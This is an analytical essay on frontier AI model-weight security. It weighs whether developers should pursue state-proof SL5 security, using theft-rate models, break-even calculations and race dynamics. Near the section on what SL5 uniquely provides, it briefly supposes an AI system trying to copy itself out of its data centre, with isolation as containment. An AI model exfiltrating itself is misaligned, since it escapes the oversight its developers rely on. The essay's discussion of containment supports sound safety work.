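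For weak security to slow companies down, they must also expect theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which people played out an AI race. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games, but it often surprised players near the end, after they had put their effort into getting ahead. If real executives are like those players, weak security exposes the weights to theft without slowing the companies down.

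### What a secure lead makes possible

A company with a secure lead can slow down and stay ahead, but if a rival might steal its model at any moment, it could lose its lead whether it slows down or not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when a company would choose to slow down. In its model, two firms each decide how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

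When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from moving ahead, the firms can't sustain a slow pace. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, and the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the leader expects its rival to do. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down if it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down would cost it about 1.5% of its expected profits, so it races too.

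The model supports the idea that leaders sometimes slow down, but it doesn't include theft. It also doesn't show that a lead is necessary for slowing down, since firms that are level can slow down together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

One company's restraint may not achieve much either. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its research, the other two slow down only a little. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three were held to the same limit. Karnofsky is more pessimistic, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

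Security may give a leading AI developer the option of slowing down, but so far there is little sign that the leaders would use it without a rule that binds everyone. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House later that month covers safety controls and audits, and Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. Anthropic does promise that when it has a clear lead, it will delay a model that could automate AI research if necessary.

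Such a rule would work better if companies secured their weights but disclosed how capable their models are. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden internal models make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival would notice soon enough. Prompt reports on internal models would therefore reduce racing, as well as helping the public prepare. Inspectors could verify the reports through hosted access, without receiving a copy of the weights.

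### When resilience becomes an excuse

Confidence in society's defences can also lead developers to neglect security. The reasoning usually starts from a true premise, such as that restrictions on a given capability can't last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extraordinary government controls are extremely costly. Its example is nuclear nonproliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be partly enforced only because bombs need enriched uranium. The Stimson Center likewise prefers resilience and openness to ever-tighter limits on access.

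These arguments are about what governments should forbid, and a company can accept them and still secure its own model weights. Theft can still matter now even if a capability will spread eventually, because defenders may need the months in between. Bernardi and colleagues want more attention paid to adaptation, but they don't offer it as a replacement for controls on capabilities.

There is no clear public case of a developer weakening its security because it trusted society's defences. The closest is Google DeepMind's recommended minimum security level of SL2+ for cyber models, which is based partly on the potential for automated defence. Keeping that minimum would be complacent if those defences failed to appear.

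Ji and Lohn recommend measuring how exposed systems are, testing how they perform under attack and shortening their recovery time. The measurements and tests can reveal complacency about resilience, but detecting complacency about security mostly requires looking at what developers do.

| Signs that secure weights have made people complacent about resilience | Signs that resilience has made people complacent about security |
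|---|---|
| Officials extend a restriction without naming the defences it is meant to give time for | A developer lowers its security level because of defences that nobody has finished |
| Repeated scans find as many exposed hospital and utility systems as before | Nobody has tested the defences against people using an unguarded model |
| Operators haven't practised recovering from an attack, or take as long as they did a year ago | A developer's plans cover theft by criminals but leave out states |
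| Defenders with access to a model find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them | A developer puts off independent security reviews or ignores their findings |

A shrinking budget is a less reliable sign, because a finished defence may cost less to maintain than to build. A cut to CISA's budget would be easier to defend if scans were finding fewer exposed water systems and hospitals were recovering faster from attacks, and hard to defend if exposure and recovery times were getting worse.

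## Decide whether to stop pursuing state-proof security

No leading developer has state-proof security yet, so stopping work on it wouldn't immediately make a company's weights easier to steal. The company would give up protection it might have had in two or three years, plus any security improvements it would have made on the way. Stopping could be a sensible way to save resources if the goal is out of reach, but it could be a bad mistake if society's defences aren't ready.

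People disagree about whether state-proof security is possible partly because they picture different attackers. Suppose "state-proof" means that a top-priority operation with a budget of up to $1 billion has an 80–90% chance of failing over two years, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4% to 0.9% a month for that attacker. A state that believed its survival depended on getting the weights would try much harder than that. A sceptic who has such a state in mind could be right even if SL5 is feasible.

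### The case for stopping

Organisations with strong reasons to protect a secret have often failed to keep it from a determined state. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish says that China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. The hackers broke into less secure contractors and worked their way in from there. Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Iran took very serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it.

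A model is harder to guard than a blueprint because the company needs to keep using it. Whenever the model runs, its weights sit in the memory of many chips, often in several data centres that serve the public. Perfectly isolating one copy does little to prevent theft while the others remain connected to the internet.

SL5 would also change how a company works. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, engineers couldn't try out code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because the company would have to test and sign every program first. Nobody could be alone in the rooms where those machines run. Large amounts of data would have to move between sites on encrypted physical drives, which might rule out training one model across several data centres. Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget.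 If only one company paid this, it might lose its lead to a competitor that didn't.

Holden Karnofsky makes the most informed version of this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would build models that its old policy seemed to require it to protect from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its competitors carried on.

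He also thinks that an unreachable goal leads to worse security than a reachable one. Faced with an unreachable goal, Anthropic's staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never took effect. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat their own best five-kilometre time will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

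A commenter on Karnofsky's post was harsher. He had told Anthropic employees for years that they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers, and they had assured him that the company was on track. If outsiders believed those assurances, they may have planned badly too. For example, someone might have supported racing ahead of China because they assumed China couldn't steal the result.

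If prevention will fail anyway, it seems better to spend the effort on making a theft less harmful, but a company that won't admit its security will fail is also unlikely to pay for the consequences. Karnofsky doesn't recommend giving up on weight security, which he still calls extremely important, but he doubts that it is the kind of security to put first. He works for a company that benefits from having fewer obligations, though his account also reflects badly on promises the company used to make.

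### Can anyone build it?

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts that security is hard and expensive, and proposes a narrower goal. He would give up on protecting most research insights, which an employee can carry out in their head, and concentrate on the weights of a few especially important models. Almost nobody needs to handle those weights directly, not even most researchers. A company could therefore run its data centre like a vault, with questions and answers passing through a few closely watched channels.

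Brundage's examples of successful security are only partly reassuring. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect private keys that billions of people rely on and that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. But keys are tiny, and their owners can keep the most valuable ones offline nearly all the time. Another example is that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and destroyed a city with it. He anticipates the objection that these weapons mostly sit unused, and replies that their owners spend heavily on keeping them ready as well as safe. That shows security and readiness are compatible, but keeping a weapon ready is still quite different from running a model for millions of customers.

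His point about cost is stronger. Governments and charities could pay for tools that every developer needs, instead of leaving each company to invent its own. He would start with confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip processes it, and with open designs that let staff query and adjust a model without being able to copy it. He says confidential computing doesn't yet scale to the largest models in commercial use. Shared research would make SL5 cheaper for everybody, which addresses the worry about competitors, but SL5 may still not arrive any sooner than Karnofsky expects.

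The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, began in March 2025 and is the main attempt to find out whether the goal is realistic. That May, its co-leader Thiergart wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, and guessed that the effort was already "about three years late". The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* estimated that activating the option would take three to six months. It also warned that, on the default path, SL5 would probably come too late for the first models that automate AI research. The draft standard now targets 2028 or 2029, with six months for activation, so the timetable may have slipped a little.

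The project is now a separate lab, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of its chief executive. She and her team are building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies and still aim for 2028. They want to protect companies' core internal operations, which is much easier than protecting a model in public use. More than 100 specialists have taken part. The draft credits OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic for their contributions, which it doesn't count as endorsements.

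So far, the results are a standard and some prototypes. The standard's 43 controls cover only the measures that companies must plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether a long-distance link between two sites can withstand an attack by a leading state. No reliable method exists for detecting poisoned training data. Current chips also fall short. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend partly on a separate processor, and chip makers don't design such protections to resist physical attacks.

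Karnofsky and the Task Force disagree less than they seem to. He is talking about securing a whole company, working at full speed, by early 2028. The Task Force is talking about securing an isolated internal network a year or so later, which nobody has yet shown to be impossible. A company that promises SL5 for all its models will almost certainly fail to deliver it, but it might succeed if it keeps SL5 as an option for one or two models that it doesn't sell.

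### Would the other defences arrive too late?

The main argument against stopping is that it could leave society unprotected until screening, patching and stockpiles are in place, which takes months or years. If the weights are stolen during that time, the company can't undo the theft by improving its security later. And if the company changes its mind, it may need a long time to rebuild the security it gave up.

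A calculation shows why a temporary lapse is so costly. Suppose that good security holds λ at 1/24 a month, and that without it λ would be 1/3. A company that drops its security and then takes six months to restore it has a 14% chance of getting through those months without a theft. With its security in place, the chance would have been 78%. (Both rates are invented, and quite high.)

The claim that security is slow to rebuild needs some qualification, because a shielded building remains after its owner loses interest. But vetted staff leave, and chip makers stop designing features for a customer who no longer wants them. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop, that a company can't influence chip designs retroactively, and that facilities, procurement and trained staff can't be added at short notice. A company can therefore activate SL5 in six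 months only if it has already spent years preparing. No company has finished most of this work, so the more immediate danger is that it never starts.

The argument also treats the time needed to build other defences as fixed, even though the reason to stop pursuing state-proof security is to use that effort to build them faster. If that time falls enough, society is no worse off.

### The break-even rule

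The deadline model gives a test, because the chance of finishing in time depends only on (λ+μ)τ. If stopping raises the theft rate from $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$, that chance stays the same when

$$(\lambda_2+\mu)\,\tau_{\text{new}} = (\lambda_1+\mu)\,\tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau_{\text{new}} = \tau\,\frac{\lambda_1+\mu}{\lambda_2+\mu}.$$

The table applies this to defences that would otherwise take 12 months. The monthly rates are illustrative. The last column gives the chance of finishing in time, which is the same whether a developer continues with the 12-month build or stops and just breaks even.

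| λ if the developer continues | λ if it stops | μ | Break-even build time | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 1/3 | 1/24 | 2.7 months | 37% |
| 1/24 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.8 months | 1% |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 9.6 months | 0.03% |

In the first row, security works fairly well and attackers have few alternatives to theft. Stopping would be a mistake unless defenders could do a year's work in under three months. If they still took the full year, their chance of finishing in time would fall from 37% to 1%.

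In the second row, attackers can easily get the capability elsewhere. To break even, defenders need to save a little over five months, which might be possible for some software projects. But their chance of finishing in time is tiny whether or not the company stops, so breaking even achieves little. To have a 37% chance, defenders would need to finish in 2.7 months with the security in place or 1.5 months without it. Anyone in this position should worry mainly about the build time.

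The third row roughly matches the pessimists' view. A state can already steal the weights easily, and stopping makes theft only somewhat easier. Saving two and a half months is enough to justify stopping, though again the defenders will almost certainly be late.

If partly finished work gives defenders some protection, the break-even time stays the same as long as they make steady progress and a single attack does damage in proportion to the work left, because the formula still depends only on (λ+μ)τ. The break-even time does change when harm accumulates month by month, as it might with ransomware. In the first row, defenders would then need to finish in about 6.9 months instead of 2.7, because a shorter build also leaves less time for harm to accumulate. Stopping is therefore easier to justify for slow, repeated cybercrime than for a single catastrophic attack.

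The effort saved by stopping might not speed up other defences. Cancelling a shielded data centre doesn't help pass a DNA screening law, though the developer's security engineers could probably help open-source maintainers with their backlog. Anyone who wants to stop should be able to say which defence will arrive sooner as a result, by how many months, and who has agreed to pay for it.

SL5 would do some things that no speed-up can replace, such as stopping a rival state from stealing a model that automates AI research. Thiergart argues that security would matter even if China had equally good models, because each side would have a strong motive to sabotage the other's work. Strong isolation might also contain an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the data centre. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes containment as a way to give alignment research more time. That research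 tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The draft standard doesn't yet include measures designed specifically to contain AI systems.

### SL5 would mostly protect later models

The break-even rule assumes good security is available from the start. SL5 isn't, which changes the comparison a great deal. Suppose a leading state would steal the weights at a monthly rate of 1/12 at SL3, 1/48 at SL4 and 1/240 at SL5, that μ is 1/24, and that defences take 24 months from the day the developer finishes the model. One company stays at SL3. Another reaches SL4 after a year. A third works only on SL5 and reaches it after two years, with no improvement before then.

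| Policy | Chance that defences are ready in time, for a model finished today | The same chance for a model finished in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at SL3 | 5% | 5% |
| Reach SL4 in one year | 11% | 22% |
| Reach SL5 in two years | 5% | 33% |

The SL5 project doesn't help today's model, because the defences are due on the same day as the security, while SL4 doubles the chance. For the later model, SL5 is clearly the best of the three options, and a company that settled for SL4 would do as well only if defenders needed less than 18 months instead of 24. These rates are also invented, and a real SL5 project would bring some improvements along the way. But the pattern should hold whenever SL5 is years off and SL4 is closer.

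This fits the Task Force's purpose for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say it is mainly for protecting a company close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. So the best reason to keep working on SL5 in late 2026 is to protect a model that doesn't exist yet. Someone who cares only about the hacking abilities of current models can reasonably ignore it.

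### Criminals and weaker states

A company could drop the SL5 goal without raising λ for criminals or ordinary state operations if it keeps working on the rest of its security. SL5 improves on SL4 mainly against a leading state's few top-priority operations.

Many thieves need only ordinary security weaknesses. Ladish describes how the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Nvidia and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. He says it is only a slight exaggeration to call the group a bunch of teenagers. They got in by tricking people and didn't need any unknown software flaws. A gang like this is also more likely than a state to post stolen weights online. For harms like ransomware or a home-made pathogen, protection against criminals may therefore do more good than protection against the best spies, and it costs much less.

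Staying at SL3 or SL4 still requires more security spending over time, because attackers improve. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting security flaws unaided. A criminal group with a model like that can attempt attacks that used to require a state's hackers. Defenses that would have stopped such a group in 2024 might not stop it in 2027, and λ will rise if the company does nothing.

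Who should pay also depends on the security level. Ladish thought companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. If he's right, a government or charity that funds SL4 may be paying for something the company would have bought anyway, while the shared research that Brundage wants would not get done without outside money. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. That makes the most sense for SL5, where the country would lose far more from a theft than the company would.

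### Stop, hold a middle level or taper

**Stopping now** makes sense for a developer whose models are about as capable as those anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from them. It could also make sense for a leading developer if the states most likely to steal its models already have equivalents, or would succeed against any security it could afford. In that case, the saved effort should go to a specific defence that passes the break-even test. The developer should say publicly that it no longer expects to keep out a leading state, so that governments and other companies don't rely on its security.

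**Holding a middle level** suits a developer that is months ahead of its rivals while important defences are unfinished. The developer would reach SL4 as soon as it can and then keep up with improving attackers. It would also pay for the slowest parts of SL5, such as negotiating with chip makers and choosing buildings that it can shield later, without isolating its research yet. This costs far less than full SL5 and preserves the six-month option. It looks like the best choice for the leading American companies at the moment. They are still around SL3, they can't put off defences against today's models until they reach SL5, and the models that need SL5 may arrive around 2028.

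A company that makes this choice can describe any level of neglect as keeping its options open. To check for this, an outside reviewer could estimate each year how many months the company would need to activate SL5. If the estimate isn't getting shorter, the company has stopped pursuing SL5 without admitting it.

**Tapering** means relaxing security as a theft becomes less harmful. Security is worth its cost as long as

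$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,H > c,$$

where $H$ is the extra harm that a theft would do now and $c$ is the monthly cost, including slower research. If the extra measures cost $20 million a month and lower the theft rate by one percentage point, they are worth keeping while a theft would add more than $2 billion of harm. A theft might add $50 billion when the model is new, $5 billion once utilities and hospitals have protected themselves, and $500 million once an open-weight equivalent appears. In that example, the company should keep the measures until the equivalent appears.

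The company can't undo a mistake, because once it has moved the weights to ordinary servers, it can never be sure that nobody copied them. It should therefore wait until $H$ is well below the threshold, say $1 billion here, and count a defence as finished only after it has passed a test against people using an unguarded model. Even then, finishing DNA screening would not justify relaxing protection of a model that could automate AI research.

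Tapering security works best one model at a time. Once others catch up to an old model, a company can move it out of its most secure network and put its newest model in, while keeping the network. If the company wants to shrink the network, it should first drop measures it can restore within days, such as long waits for approval, and keep the vetted staff and special hardware until last.

### Events that should reopen the decision

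A coordinated slowdown would strengthen the case for SL5 more than anything else. Karnofsky's objection is mostly that SL5 would slow Anthropic down while others kept going. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each would have more time to isolate a network and would fall behind much less by doing so. Such a slowdown has some support inside the industry. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

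Other developments would favour moving from a middle level towards SL5. The government might offer to help vet staff, or a chip maker might start selling hardware that protects weights without relying on another processor. Skilled attackers invited by the Task Force might fail to break into one of its mock data centres. If a company's own tests show that it is close to automating AI research, it should start the six-month activation before it finishes the model.

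The case for stopping would strengthen if attackers repeatedly breached the prototypes, or if the target date slipped well past the arrival of automated AI research. An open-weight model that matched the leading model in the most dangerous capabilities would weaken the reason for guarding that generation, though perhaps not the next. A confirmed theft by a state is harder to interpret. Further protection of the stolen model would do almost nothing against that state, and the theft would be evidence that λ is higher than the company thought. But the state would soon want the successor too, so the company would have to decide again whether better security could protect it for long enough.
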